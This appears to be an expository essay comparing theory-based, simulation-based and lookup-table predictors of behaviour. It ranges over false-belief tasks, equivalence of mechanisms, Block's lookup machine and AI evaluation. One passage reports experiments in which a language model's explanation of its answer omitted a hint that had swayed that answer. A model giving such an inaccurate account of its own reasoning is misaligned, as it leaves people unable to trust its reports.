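# Theory-of-mind prediction and statistical prediction of behaviour: do identical outputs mean the same mechanism?

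## What the question asks

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people and use them to predict what those people will do. The best-known test is the false-belief task, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. A child hears a story about a boy called Maxi, who puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves the chocolate to another cupboard. The experimenter asks the child where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. The right answer is the original cupboard, because Maxi did not see the move and still believes the chocolate is there. A child who considers only where the chocolate is now will wrongly point to the second cupboard.

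Each child in the study followed two such stories. None of the three- to four-year-olds answered correctly in both stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine, according to the abstract in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, an entry in an online catalogue of proposed psychological adaptations. Poor memory explains few of the failures, since the four- to six-year-olds had forgotten the starting place in only about a fifth of the cases where they answered wrongly. Wimmer and Perner concluded that children become able to represent what another person believes at around four to six.

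However, there are several ways to reach a correct answer. A child could use a theory that people look for things where they believe them to be, and that Maxi's belief depends on what Maxi saw. A child could also simulate Maxi by pretending to have seen only what Maxi saw and to want the chocolate, then noting where they would look. A table of past behaviour with no entry for beliefs would also give the correct answer, provided it recorded that people returning for an object mostly go to the place where they left it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), a theory needs a large store of information about how minds work, while a simulation needs little because the predictor uses their own decision-making.

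A predictor is any system that takes in facts about a person and a situation and predicts what the person will do. Its mechanism is the set of internal parts, states and steps that produce the answer from the input. The theory, the simulation and the table all pick the original cupboard, but their mechanisms have little in common. The question is whether matching answers can ever show that two predictors work in the same way and, if they cannot, whether the predictors' mistakes are better evidence of how they work.

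Child psychologists face this problem in practice. Some researchers hold that children aged four and over who pass the task use much simpler rules of thumb instead of reasoning about beliefs. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) describe puzzling results that seem to support this view, from control stories in which the character's belief is true. When there are only two places to choose from, a child could pass by using a rule such as "anyone who missed the move will go to the wrong place". A child who understands that beliefs can be false may also fail the task for other reasons. As Bloom and German (2000) point out, the child has to follow two characters through a story, work out what one of them could not have seen, and remember where the object was and where it is now.

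### Three senses of "same outputs"

Two predictors can agree on the cases tested, on all the cases that will ever arise, or on all possible cases. People who call two systems "behaviourally identical" often don't say which they mean, even though the difference is important.

Agreement on the cases tested is the weakest of these, and a little algebra shows how weak. Suppose a computer receives the numbers 1 to 5 and returns each one unchanged. The obvious guess is that it copies its input. But Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, takes from the philosopher Owen Flanagan a machine that computes

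(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n.

For every input from 1 to 5, one of the brackets is zero, so the product is zero and the machine returns n. Nobody could tell from those five matching answers that it returns 126 for 6 and 727 for 7.

More tests help, but they never settle which mechanism produced the outputs. In 1956 Edward Moore proved that, for any finite-state machine and any finite set of experiments on it, there are other machines that would have produced the same results but that some further experiment would tell apart from it. This is because, as *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains, the recorded behaviour could follow from the complete rules of a small machine or from part of the rules of a larger one. Experiments can therefore establish a minimum number of states for a machine, but not a maximum.

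Agreement on all the cases that will arise is much stronger, but it can still mislead. In *What is Cognitive Science?* (1998), Pylyshyn imagines a mysterious box that sends out electrical spikes. A double spike usually comes before a single one, but after one particular longer pattern the order reverses. An engineer could easily build a simulator that follows this rule and matches the box as long as the box does its usual job, yet learn almost nothing about how the box works. The box transmits English in Morse code, where a single spike stands for e, a double spike for i and the longer pattern for c, so the regularity is just the spelling rule "i before e except after c". If the box were fed German, the regularity would disappear, but the simulator would go on as before. If nobody ever feeds it German, the difference never shows. Two predictors of human behaviour could likewise agree about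 every situation that people actually get into and disagree about one that never comes up.

Replacing the final "+ n" in the formula for Flanagan's machine with "+ (2n − n)" produces a formula that gives the same result in every possible case. But a machine running the longer formula doubles n and then subtracts n, which a machine running the shorter one never does. Flanagan thought that both formulas should count as genuine explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller objects that they are incompatible descriptions of the states the computer passes through. Buller is surely right if the question is about mechanism, because whether the computer doubles n is a matter of fact.

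In each of these senses, therefore, two predictors can give identical outputs while using different mechanisms, but the evidence needed to detect the difference varies. If they agree only on the cases tested, one more well-chosen case may distinguish them. If they agree on every case that will arise, an experimenter has to create a situation that does not occur in ordinary life. If they agree on all possible cases, no output can reveal the difference, and the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the time a predictor takes or its internal workings.

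### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists call two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also do so by the same steps on the same kinds of internal representation. The philosopher Jerry Fodor drew an early distinction of this kind, which Rosenberg and Mackintosh (1973) discussed in *On Fodor's Distinction Between Strong and Weak Equivalence in Machine Simulation*. Pylyshyn made strong equivalence the aim of psychological theory, because a theory that only reproduces what people do in the laboratory leaves out how they do it.

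*Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* (Dawson, 2022) illustrates weak equivalence with ELIZA, a conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a therapist by fitting the user's sentences into templates and building replies from them. Some users were hard to persuade that they were not talking to a human, although Weizenbaum had never meant the program to understand anything. Calling ELIZA weakly equivalent to a human is generous, because it matched one only in the conversations people happened to have with it.

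Buller gives a more exact definition. Take two procedures that are already weakly equivalent. They are also strongly equivalent if, in any system able to run both:

- each intermediate state S of one procedure has exactly one counterpart, f(S), in the other; and
- whenever the one procedure goes from S₁ to S₂, the other goes from f(S₁) to f(S₂).

The formulas ending in "+ n" and "+ (2n − n)" fail this test because the state in which the machine holds 2n has no counterpart. Dawson, following Pylyshyn, also requires the two systems to share their basic built-in operations, much as two programs might share a programming language. By that stricter standard, matching steps are not enough if the systems carry out the individual steps differently.

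### Marr's three levels of description

David Marr, who studied vision, proposed a scheme that helps to locate these differences. He explains it using a supermarket cash register in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his 1982 book *Vision*.

The computational level concerns what the register does and why. It adds, and addition is the right operation because the order of the goods should not change the bill and returning an item should cancel its price. The level of representation and algorithm concerns how the register writes numbers and what procedure it applies to them. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, XXXVII or 100101, and a procedure that suits one notation may work very badly in another. Multiplication, for example, is hard in Roman numerals. The hardware level concerns the wheels or transistors. A child who adds two numbers from right to left, carrying where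 necessary, may be using the same algorithm as the register with entirely different hardware. Marr's earlier *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) listed four levels instead of these three.

Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and representations. In Maxi's case, the task at the computational level is to predict where Maxi will look from what he saw and what he wants. A theory, a simulation and a table all do this, but they differ at the level of algorithm and representation.

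The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves "mechanism" for the physical structure and calls the information-processing a "process", so a child and a cash register could share a process without sharing a mechanism. In a wider sense, "mechanism" covers steps as well as parts. In that sense the child and the cash register have something important in common, and theorists of mind-reading disagree mostly about the steps.

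### Response times, errors and a multiplication example

Psychologists can measure the by-products of an algorithm running in someone's head, though nobody can watch the algorithm itself. Comparing two calculators shows why these by-products are informative.

One calculator, the table calculator, stores the product of every pair of digits and combines them as in school multiplication. Given 17 × 8, it looks up 7 × 8 = 56 and 1 × 8 = 8, shifts the 8 one place to make 80, and adds 80 and 56 to get 136. The other, the adding calculator, stores no products and adds eight 17s one at a time, getting 34, 51, 68, 85, 102, 119 and finally 136.

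The two calculators give the same answer to every problem but do different amounts of work. Going from 17 × 8 to 17 × 80 requires 72 more additions from the adding calculator and almost no extra work from the table calculator. If each step takes time, we can tell them apart by timing them. Pylyshyn calls this relative complexity evidence. He also applies it to stored answers, arguing that if a calculator is unusually quick at the logarithm of 1, one should ask whether it computes that answer or looks it up.

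The same reasoning applies to people. In a 1966 experiment that Pylyshyn describes, Saul Sternberg had volunteers memorise a short list of items and then say whether a given item was on it. Response times rose steadily with the length of the list, which suggests that people check the items one by one. If they stopped at a match, each extra item should have added only about half as much time to a "yes" as to a "no", because on average they would get only halfway through the list before finding the item. Each extra item added the same amount of time to both answers, so people apparently go through the whole list even after finding a match, though it does not feel that way to them.

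Buller notes that the same procedure runs faster on one machine than on another, so a time in seconds does not by itself show how many steps were taken. The relevant evidence is how the time changes from problem to problem. Buller argues that even these changes can distinguish between theories only if each kind of computational step corresponds to one kind of brain state. Without that link, there is no reason to expect more steps to take longer.

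Errors are informative in two ways. The number of errors can rise with the number of steps, since each step is another chance of error. The kind of error can reveal what the system stores and how it uses it. Suppose the table calculator has 54 stored for 7 × 8. It then gives 134 for 17 × 8 (the right answer is 136), 214 for 27 × 8 (the right answer is 216), and 594 for 77 × 8 (the right answer is 616), where it uses the faulty entry twice. It still gets 16 × 8 right, because it doesn't need that entry. The adding calculator has no such entry, so this fault can't affect it. But if it stops one addition early, it gives 119 for 17 × 8 and 112 for 16 × 8, and every answer is too low by the number it was adding.

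A failure mode is a characteristic way of going wrong, together with the conditions that bring it on. The argument from error is the inference from a pattern of wrong predictions to the mechanism behind them. Marr relied on the same idea in the study of vision, writing that different algorithms "tend to fail in radically different ways" at the limits of their performance or without information they need. Marr and Tomaso Poggio gave up their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes, largely because of evidence from human perception, and proposed another for the same task.

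Human errors can be as specific as the calculator's. Dawson describes a study in which people who saw letters briefly mistook E for F or L more often than they mistook F or L for E. That makes sense if the visual system builds a letter stroke by stroke, because an E with one stroke missing can look like an F, and an E with two missing can look like an L. If the system only compared whole shapes for similarity, there would be no obvious reason for errors to be more common in one direction.

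If this idea holds for predictors of people, a predictor that uses a theory should go wrong where its information about minds is false or missing. One that simulates the other person should go wrong where its own thinking differs from theirs, and one that looks up past behaviour in a table should go wrong where the situation is unlike any on record.

Buller points out a limit to this. If two rival theories match a person's answers in every case, they match the wrong answers too, so errors cannot decide between them. For example, someone could give the adding calculator an extra instruction to subtract 2, or 20, or 200, according to the place, whenever a 7 in one number meets an 8 in the other. It would then answer 134 to 17 × 8 and reproduce every other mistake of the faulty table. This explanation's oddity counts against it, because someone would have to program the whole pattern of errors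 into the adding calculator, whereas one bad entry in the table accounts for all of them.

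## Whether matching outputs can settle how a system works

Many philosophers have thought that if two systems would give the same answers in every possible situation, including ones that never arise, no difference in their internal workings could make one intelligent and the other not. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine to refute this view.

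### Block's lookup machine

Block criticises a behavioural definition of intelligence, where intelligence means having any thought or reason at all. The definition comes from the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, say an hour. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Under the crudest version of the definition, anything that passes is intelligent.

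Block improves the definition before attacking it. A machine could pass by luck, so the definition should require a lasting disposition to pass. Judges are also easy to fool. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to ELIZA in private. The definition should therefore drop the judge and require only sensible replies. (Block doubts that a behaviourist can say what "sensible" means, but accepts the term for the sake of argument.) Finally, an intelligent being may be paralysed or pretend to be stupid, so the capacity to reply sensibly should be enough. Intelligence then becomes the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks, including remarks that nobody ever makes.

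Block's machine has this capacity. People can type only a finite number of different texts in an hour, so a team of programmers with unlimited time could list every hour-long conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might answer as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would. The machine then works like this:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
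2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

The machine continues in this way until the hour is up. If the judge tells it the story of Maxi and the chocolate and asks where he will look, it will name the original cupboard. If the judge asks why, it will reply that Maxi did not see his mother move the chocolate. It produces both answers only by matching strings of letters, without ever working out what Maxi believes.

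Block concludes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

Block considers the objection that every computer owes its cleverness to its programmers. He replies that programmers could give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, and its solutions would then be its own. But if the lookup machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. He adds in a footnote that the machine is unintelligent because its processing is elementary, not because of its debt to its programmers, so it would be just as stupid if a cosmic accident had produced it.

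Block's psychologism rules out at least one kind of internal processing as a basis for intelligence and leaves room for many others. Suppose Martians behaved just like us, traded with us and wrote for our journals, but psychologists found that their minds worked very differently. For example, humans might reason directly in the sentences of their own language, while Martians first translated everything into a logical notation. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that the Martians were intelligent. Block says only that the lookup machine's processing is not rich enough, and admits being unable to say much about what this richness is.

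### Replies from those who think behaviour is enough

The philosopher Michael Dummett put the opposing view in 1976, in a passage that Block quotes. Dummett wrote that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to speaking a language, we could credit it with implicit knowledge of the correct theory of meaning for that language. We would have as much right to do this for the robot as for a human speaker, "even though their internal mechanisms were entirely different".

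Dummett therefore accepts that the mechanisms may differ, and denies only that the difference affects what the robot knows. By the same reasoning, we could say that two predictors of behaviour have the same tacit knowledge of how beliefs work, meaning information that guides their answers although they cannot state it. But this would not show how either predictor reaches those answers.

Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, defends a more recent position of this kind, input-output functionalism, which holds that a system with the same input-output properties as your brain has the same beliefs as you, however it is wired. Pelczar illustrates it with a new version of Block's machine. Surgeons remove your brain and connect your body by radio to a computer with a huge workbook of spreadsheets. Each row lists a possible state of your senses, the movement your body should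 make in response, and the number of the sheet to open next. Your body then behaves exactly as it would have with your brain. An input-output functionalist says that the workbook has a mind. Most functionalists disagree because they think the internal organisation matters too. But both sides accept that the workbook operates differently from a brain, since the example depends on that difference.

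Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees with Block that the lookup machine is not intelligent, but for a different reason. He argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows its lack of intelligence, and that its processing is irrelevant. If so, Block's example supports a form of behaviourism.

The machine's conversation would have odd gaps. For example, it could not discuss this week's news if the programmers finished their list last year. Block answers that someone can be intelligent and know nothing about current events, and that the programmers could choose to imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has been away for 25 years.

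Block also extends the machine to all behaviour. An intelligent creature could have eyes that work like a film camera and send its brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only a finite number of these series can occur in a given time, so the programmers could list them all and store a suitable action for each. This robot could read today's newspaper and discuss it. Ben-Yami's objection looks weak against it, because the robot's behaviour would match a person's in every way for as long as its list lasted.

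These philosophers disagree about what it takes to be intelligent or to have a mind, but none of them gives a reason to think that systems with matching outputs must work the same way.

### How large the table would have to be

A more practical objection is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose there are ten sensible ways to continue a conversation at each word. Two words then allow 100 conversations, three allow 1,000, and 100 allow 10¹⁰⁰. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table that used one atom per conversation could not cover conversations longer than about 80 words. Block's rough estimate for an hour's conversation is 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

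In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) used this growth to calculate how long a test would have to be to expose a machine that relies on memory. Shieber estimated that the universe can store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits, based on the smallest region of space that could hold one bit. English carries about five bits of information per word, equivalent to 32 equally likely choices for each word. At that rate, the possible conversations outnumber the available bits after about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could store 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, a test of 800 words would be long enough.

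Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, refined the estimate. People speak at about 200 words a minute, which is 16.7 bits a second. If a store holds N bits, the longest conversation it can cover is therefore

t = log₂(N) / 16.7 seconds.

Each extra second requires a store about 100,000 times larger, so even enormous differences in size have little effect on the result. Every row of this table except the last assumes that each smallest possible region of space holds one bit.

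| Size of the store | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| The whole universe | 36.6 seconds |
| A universe ten times older | 37.2 seconds |
| As far as light travels during the conversation | 27.1 seconds |
| The Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| A ball one mile in radius | 23.1 seconds |
| The same ball, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

A machine with a much smaller table could still pass if it happened to contain the conversations that the judge tried. Shieber shows that this is very unlikely if the judge picks the tests at random from all the possible ones. If a machine would fail more than half of all possible tests, its chance of passing over three-quarters of k random tests is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. But this calculation does not apply if the judge keeps to topics that the designers prepared for. Shieber's example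 is a "cooked demo", which can greatly impress an audience without proving anything about the machine's general ability.

Block has two answers to the objection from size. The first is that the machine might be physically possible, for instance if matter were infinitely divisible and a head-sized tape could hold any amount of information. Shieber replies that current physics limits how much information a region can hold, however finely matter divides. Block's second answer is a smaller machine that combines a few stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's and only has to do as well as a bored and distracted human. Drew McDermott objects to this second answer in *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014), arguing that the table has to be exhaustive. This seems right, because a complete table clearly does not think, whereas nobody knows what the smaller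 machine would have to contain to succeed.

Block's better answer is that it doesn't matter whether the memorising machine is physically possible. The behavioural definition is a claim about what intelligence is, so a merely conceivable example can refute it. In a comment on an internet forum, NedBlock (2010) wrote "Of course the machine is impossible" and added that this did not matter because the point was conceptual. Shieber had already granted in 2007 that Block was right in principle. In 2014 Shieber called the memorising-machine objection invalid, but that conclusion concerns machines that could exist.

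The size argument shows that any machine that could exist and can talk sensibly on any subject for several minutes must work out its replies from something far more compact than a list of conversations. But many compact mechanisms can produce the same answers. The table calculator and the adding calculator agree on every multiplication, and both are small. Block imagines a computer that predicts what you will type by working out the movements of every particle in your body. Its steps would be nothing like your thoughts, even though it would need no table of conversations and could simulate a year with the same equipment as an hour.

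The argument is also much weaker for narrow tasks. Suppose a predictor only has to predict where someone will look for an object, and each situation is described by 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the person saw the move. There are 2²⁰ possible situations, or about a million, and a phone could easily store an answer for each. Pruss (2024) proposes excluding lookup machines from the Turing Test by limiting a machine's memory to roughly that of a human. This limit would exclude Block's machine but not this table.

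### Moore's theorem

Shieber's argument depends on a limit to the machine's memory. Moore proved in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) that without such a limit, no finite set of experiments can settle how a machine would behave in future, let alone how it works.

Suppose the longest experiment on a box feeds it 100 inputs. A second machine could follow the same rules as the box but also count its inputs, and give a different output after the 101st. It would have produced the same results as the box in every experiment so far. A longer experiment could expose this machine, but it would not rule out one that changes its behaviour only after more inputs than that experiment used.

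*Automata Studies*, the book that contains Moore's paper, also has an early version of Block's objection. Shieber notes that its editors, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, pointed out that a machine with a complete "dictionary" of responses would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking without thinking in the usual sense. Block's machine resembles the counting machine because it matches a person for an hour and then runs out of stored conversations. Block replies that people have limits too, and that no human could pass a Turing Test lasting 500 years.

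If a tester knows that a machine has at most n internal states and can restart it at will, trying every sequence of 2n − 1 inputs is enough to determine how it will respond to any sequence of inputs. With two possible inputs and at most ten states, this takes about half a million sequences. But even complete knowledge of the outputs does not show which steps the machine uses to produce them, because machines that are only weakly equivalent would pass all the same tests.

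### The behavioural standard in AI evaluation

*Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) argues that AI researchers still rely on the standard of evidence that Block attacked. In 1950 Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether their behaviour could pass for a person's. Later researchers built their tests on the same assumption, usually without defending it.

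According to Konigsberg, this did little harm while the tests were narrow. Nobody concluded from Deep Blue's victory over the world chess champion that the computer understood chess. But a single language model can answer questions about mathematics, medicine and law, and people have begun to treat high scores across many subjects as evidence of understanding. Konigsberg distinguishes claims about a model's performance, such as that GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, a set of questions on 57 academic subjects, from claims about how it produces its answers, such as that it has a broad understanding of language. Claims of the second kind need their own evidence.

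Any correct answer could have come from several mechanisms. A model might get the same score by breaking a problem into parts and solving each one, by remembering a similar problem from its training, or by picking up on some feature of the wording. Turing argued that we have only behaviour to go on with other people too, but Konigsberg disagrees. We also know that other people have nervous systems like ours, grew up as we did and share our evolutionary history. That is a good reason to expect two adults who give the same answer to have reached it in similar ways, but that reason does not apply to an adult and a computer.

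Konigsberg proposes that AI researchers follow the example of psychologists, who from the late 1950s stopped treating observable behaviour as all they could study. In 1971, for instance, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. People took about one second longer for every 60 degrees of rotation between the drawings. This suggests that they were turning one of the objects in their minds, which researchers could not have inferred from right and wrong answers alone.

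However, a test that observes only inputs and outputs can help tell mechanisms apart, so Konigsberg goes too far in saying that none can. One of the paper's own examples is a 2023 study in which researchers added an irrelevant sentence to simple mathematics problems. In some conditions, the scores of GPT-3.5 and other models of the time fell by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers saw only the models' answers, but they learned something about how the models worked because they had chosen their inputs well. These results are weak evidence about today's models, and they do not prove that the older ones relied on memory, since a pupil who can do arithmetic may also assume that every number in a problem is there to be used.

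Asking a model to explain its answer is less helpful, because the explanation is another output. Konigsberg cites experiments in which researchers hinted to a model that a particular answer was correct. The hint affected the model's choice, but its explanation did not mention the hint. Block's machine could likewise give a good explanation of Maxi's behaviour without considering his beliefs.

Konigsberg instead recommends designing tests on which rival mechanisms should fail on different problems. A system that reasons should do better on problems with a familiar structure and new content than on problems with a new structure and familiar content. The reverse should hold for a system that relies on memory. The quality of such a test depends on how accurately its designers describe what each mechanism would get wrong. To test predictors of human behaviour this way, they must first work out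 how someone would use a theory or a simulation to predict what another person will do.

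## Predicting people by theory and by simulation

An aeronautical engineer can predict how a new plane will behave at a certain speed by calculating the answer from the plane's specifications and aerodynamic theory, or by testing a model in a wind tunnel. Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, use this comparison to explain the two main accounts of how people predict each other. According to theory-theory, people do something like the calculation, using a largely unconscious body of information about how minds work. According to simulation theory, they do something like the wind-tunnel test, using their own minds as the model.

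People usually make these predictions in their heads, where simulation works differently for planes and people. An engineer could memorise the textbook and calculate a plane's behaviour mentally. But an engineer who only imagines a model in a wind tunnel has no model to observe, and must already know how planes behave to imagine the right result. Someone who imagines another person making a decision can use their own mind as the model, by making the decision themselves as if in that person's situation.

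### Prediction by theory

The theory that theory-theorists have in mind links what people perceive, believe, want and do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples of laws such a theory might contain. By the law of sight, someone with working eyes who looks at an object in good conditions will see it. By the law of the practical syllogism, someone who wants an outcome and believes that a certain action will bring it about will decide to take that action. Both laws hold only if nothing interferes.

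To predict where Maxi will look for his chocolate, the predictor starts with the facts of the story and applies general rules to them:

1. Maxi saw the chocolate in the first cupboard, and people believe what they see. He therefore came to believe that it was there.
2. Maxi was out when his mother moved it, and people keep a belief until they learn something that changes it. He therefore still believes that it is there.
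3. Maxi wants the chocolate, and people do what they think will get them what they want. He will therefore open the first cupboard.

Hardly anyone is aware of reasoning like this. Alvin Goldman, who defends simulation theory, objected that philosophers have struggled to state the laws that people supposedly use all the time, and doubted that four-year-olds could have learned them. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, points out that the same objections would apply to grammar. Linguists find it hard to write down the rules of English, yet few doubt that speakers, including young children, rely on such rules. The objections therefore only slightly weaken theory-theory if people's knowledge of the laws is tacit.

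Stich and Nichols (1995), in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, use "theory" broadly, to mean any stored body of information about psychological processes and how they lead to behaviour, even if it is wrong. A table that records only where people went in the past would not count, because it contains nothing about psychological processes. A theory could consist of strict laws, or of rules of thumb and typical cases, like most people's knowledge of cooking or good manners. People might store it as something like sentences or in the connections of a neural network. Theory-theorists disagree about its origin. Some argue that children work it out from evidence, as scientists do, and others that much of it is innate.

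A predictor of this kind goes wrong where its generalisations are false or missing. Suppose the theory has rules about what people learn by seeing but none about what they learn by hearing. If Maxi heard his mother moving the chocolate and knew what the sound meant, the predictor would still predict that he would open the first cupboard. If the theory includes the false rule that people never forget where they put things, the predictor will make mistakes about a child who hid some chocolate a month ago. A bad rule affects every prediction that depends on it and no others, much like the table calculator's wrong entry for 7 × 8.

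According to theory-theorists, three-year-olds make mistakes because their theory of how people behave is inadequate. A young child may know that people go and get what they want, but have no rule for someone whose belief is false. That child will predict that Maxi will look in the second cupboard, where the chocolate is. On this account, children pass the test once they have replaced their first theory with a better one.

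### Inverse planning

Cognitive scientists have given theory-theory a mathematical form. As Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, explain, the usual approach is to build a network that links beliefs and desires to actions by probabilities. An observer can use it forwards, to predict an action from a belief and a desire, or backwards, to infer the belief and desire from an action. Planning goes from a goal to the actions that would achieve it, so researchers call the backwards use inverse planning. It relies on Bayes' rule:

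P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The term on the left is the probability that the person has a certain belief and desire, given what they did. To find it, the observer multiplies the probability that someone with that belief and desire would act this way by the probability of the belief and desire before the action. The symbol ∝ means that the observer must then scale the results to add up to 1. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) gives a more general version that covers any mental state and takes the person's surroundings into account.

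Suppose you see Maxi come home, but don't know whether he watched his mother through the window. He goes to the first cupboard. With some invented probabilities, the calculation is as follows:

| Maxi's belief and desire | Probability before | Chance of choosing the first cupboard | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the chocolate and thinks it is in the first cupboard | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
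| Wants the chocolate and thinks it is in the second cupboard | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Wants something else, which could be in either cupboard | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The products add up to 0.58, and dividing each by 0.58 gives the last column. Maxi's choice has raised the probability that he wants the chocolate and has a false belief about it from 50% to 78%. The total is also the forward prediction. Before Maxi chose, you should have given him a 58% chance of going to the first cupboard. If you had known that he wanted the chocolate and that he had not seen it being moved, only the first row would have applied, and you should have said 90%.

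Researchers often get the chances in the middle column from an assumption that people are roughly rational. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), for example, the probability of an action depends on how much it costs to reach the goal that way:

P(action | goal) ∝ e^(−β × cost)

The number β sets how strongly the number of steps affects Maxi's choice. Suppose β is 1.1 and opening the wrong cupboard first would add two steps. Maxi is e^2.2 (about nine) times as likely to start with the cupboard where he thinks the chocolate is as with the other one, which gives the 0.9 and 0.1 in the table. If β is 0, he ignores the extra steps and picks a cupboard at random.

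This rule allows for occasional slips but not for people who are systematically irrational, a limit that the NIPE paper acknowledges. It also gives bad results if β is wrong. If Maxi opens cupboards at random, every figure in the middle column should be 0.5. His choice is then no evidence of what he believes, and the probability of the first row should have stayed at 50%. An observer who assumed that β was 1.1 would be much too confident because of a false generalisation about how people act.

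A network for Maxi's kitchen has a fixed number of parts and would be useless for predicting, say, a game of poker, so it is not a whole theory of mind. Chandra and colleagues therefore compare a theory of mind to a small programming language with terms such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks", in which someone can write a new model for each situation. Changing the language changes the theory. For example, a language that cannot express false beliefs could represent a three-year-old's theory, which makes precise the idea that a child's theory lacks something.

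Bayes' rule does not specify how the observer works out what someone with a given belief and desire would do. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) suggests that an observer can estimate this "by imagining the agent's planning process". The observer might do so with stored information about how people plan, as theory-theorists would expect, or by using their own ability to plan, as simulation theorists would. In Marr's terms, the formula describes the computation and not the algorithm, so a close match between the formula and people's judgements would not show which account is right.

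### Prediction by simulation

Stich and Nichols start from a simple picture of how people make decisions. Everyone has beliefs, which come from perception and inference, and desires, some of which come from bodily needs such as thirst. A decision-making system uses these to produce a decision, which goes to the systems that control movement. In a simulation, the predictor takes their own decision-making system "off-line" by disconnecting it from the control of movement and giving it pretend beliefs and desires.

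A simulator would predict Maxi's behaviour in these steps:

1. The predictor sets aside their own knowledge that the chocolate is in the second cupboard.
2. The predictor pretends to believe that it is in the first cupboard, and to want it.
3. The predictor's decision-making system processes these inputs as it would process real ones and produces a decision to open the first cupboard. The predictor does not get up, because the system is off-line.
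4. The predictor attributes this decision to Maxi.

The third step replaces the law of the practical syllogism. The predictor doesn't need to know that people do what they think will get them what they want, because the predictor's own decision-making system already works that way. The process may be unconscious, so that the predictor notices only the answer.

Simulation can also work backwards, from an action to the motives behind it. Stich and Nichols imagine that a stranger approaches you in a restaurant and starts speaking a foreign language. To explain this, you could try out pretend beliefs and desires until some lead you to decide to do the same. Perhaps the stranger speaks no other language and wants to ask you something, or hopes to impress you or make you laugh. You then choose the most plausible explanation, and might rule out the joke if you know that the stranger never jokes.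 This is a rough version of inverse planning. You use your own decisions to estimate how likely the action would be given each motive, and your background knowledge to estimate how likely each motive was. According to Goldman, when you lack that knowledge, you assume that the stranger's beliefs are ones that would be natural for you.

A simulation can fail because the two minds work differently or because the pretend inputs are wrong. Suppose Maxi always searches the nearest cupboard first, wherever he thinks the chocolate is. You could give your decision-making system the right belief and desire and still get the wrong answer, because it works differently from his. Now suppose he decides just as you do, but watched his mother through the window without your knowing. Then only the pretend belief is wrong. Better information about what Maxi saw would correct the second mistake but not the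 first.

A common cause of wrong inputs is failing to set aside what you know or want yourself. The philosopher Robert Gordon calls the extreme case "total projection", in which the predictor makes no allowance for differences between themselves and the other person. Someone who predicts Maxi's behaviour this way will expect him to look in the second cupboard. Language models can make similar mistakes. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), models reading the same transcript identified another party's top priority 66.6% of the time when their own preferences matched that party's, but 51.6% of the time when their preferences were the inverse.

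According to simulation theorists, three-year-olds fail the false-belief task because they can't yet imagine a view of the world that differs enough from their own. Gordon and Goldman point out that autistic children, who are typically poor at pretend play, often make the same mistake. Davies judges that both accounts explain the results reasonably well. Children may answer "the second cupboard" because their theory has no place for false beliefs or because their simulation includes too much of their own knowledge, and the mistake alone does not show which.

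### Gordon, Goldman and Heal

Simulation theory is a family of views. Stich and Nichols's account is closest to the version Goldman put forward in 1989, and in 1992 Goldman described their account as "mostly quite faithful" to it. In Goldman's later, more detailed model, the predictor simulates Maxi's decision, then looks inward and recognises the result as a decision, and then judges that Maxi will make it. The predictor must therefore be able to identify their own mental states and have concepts such as "belief" and "decision".

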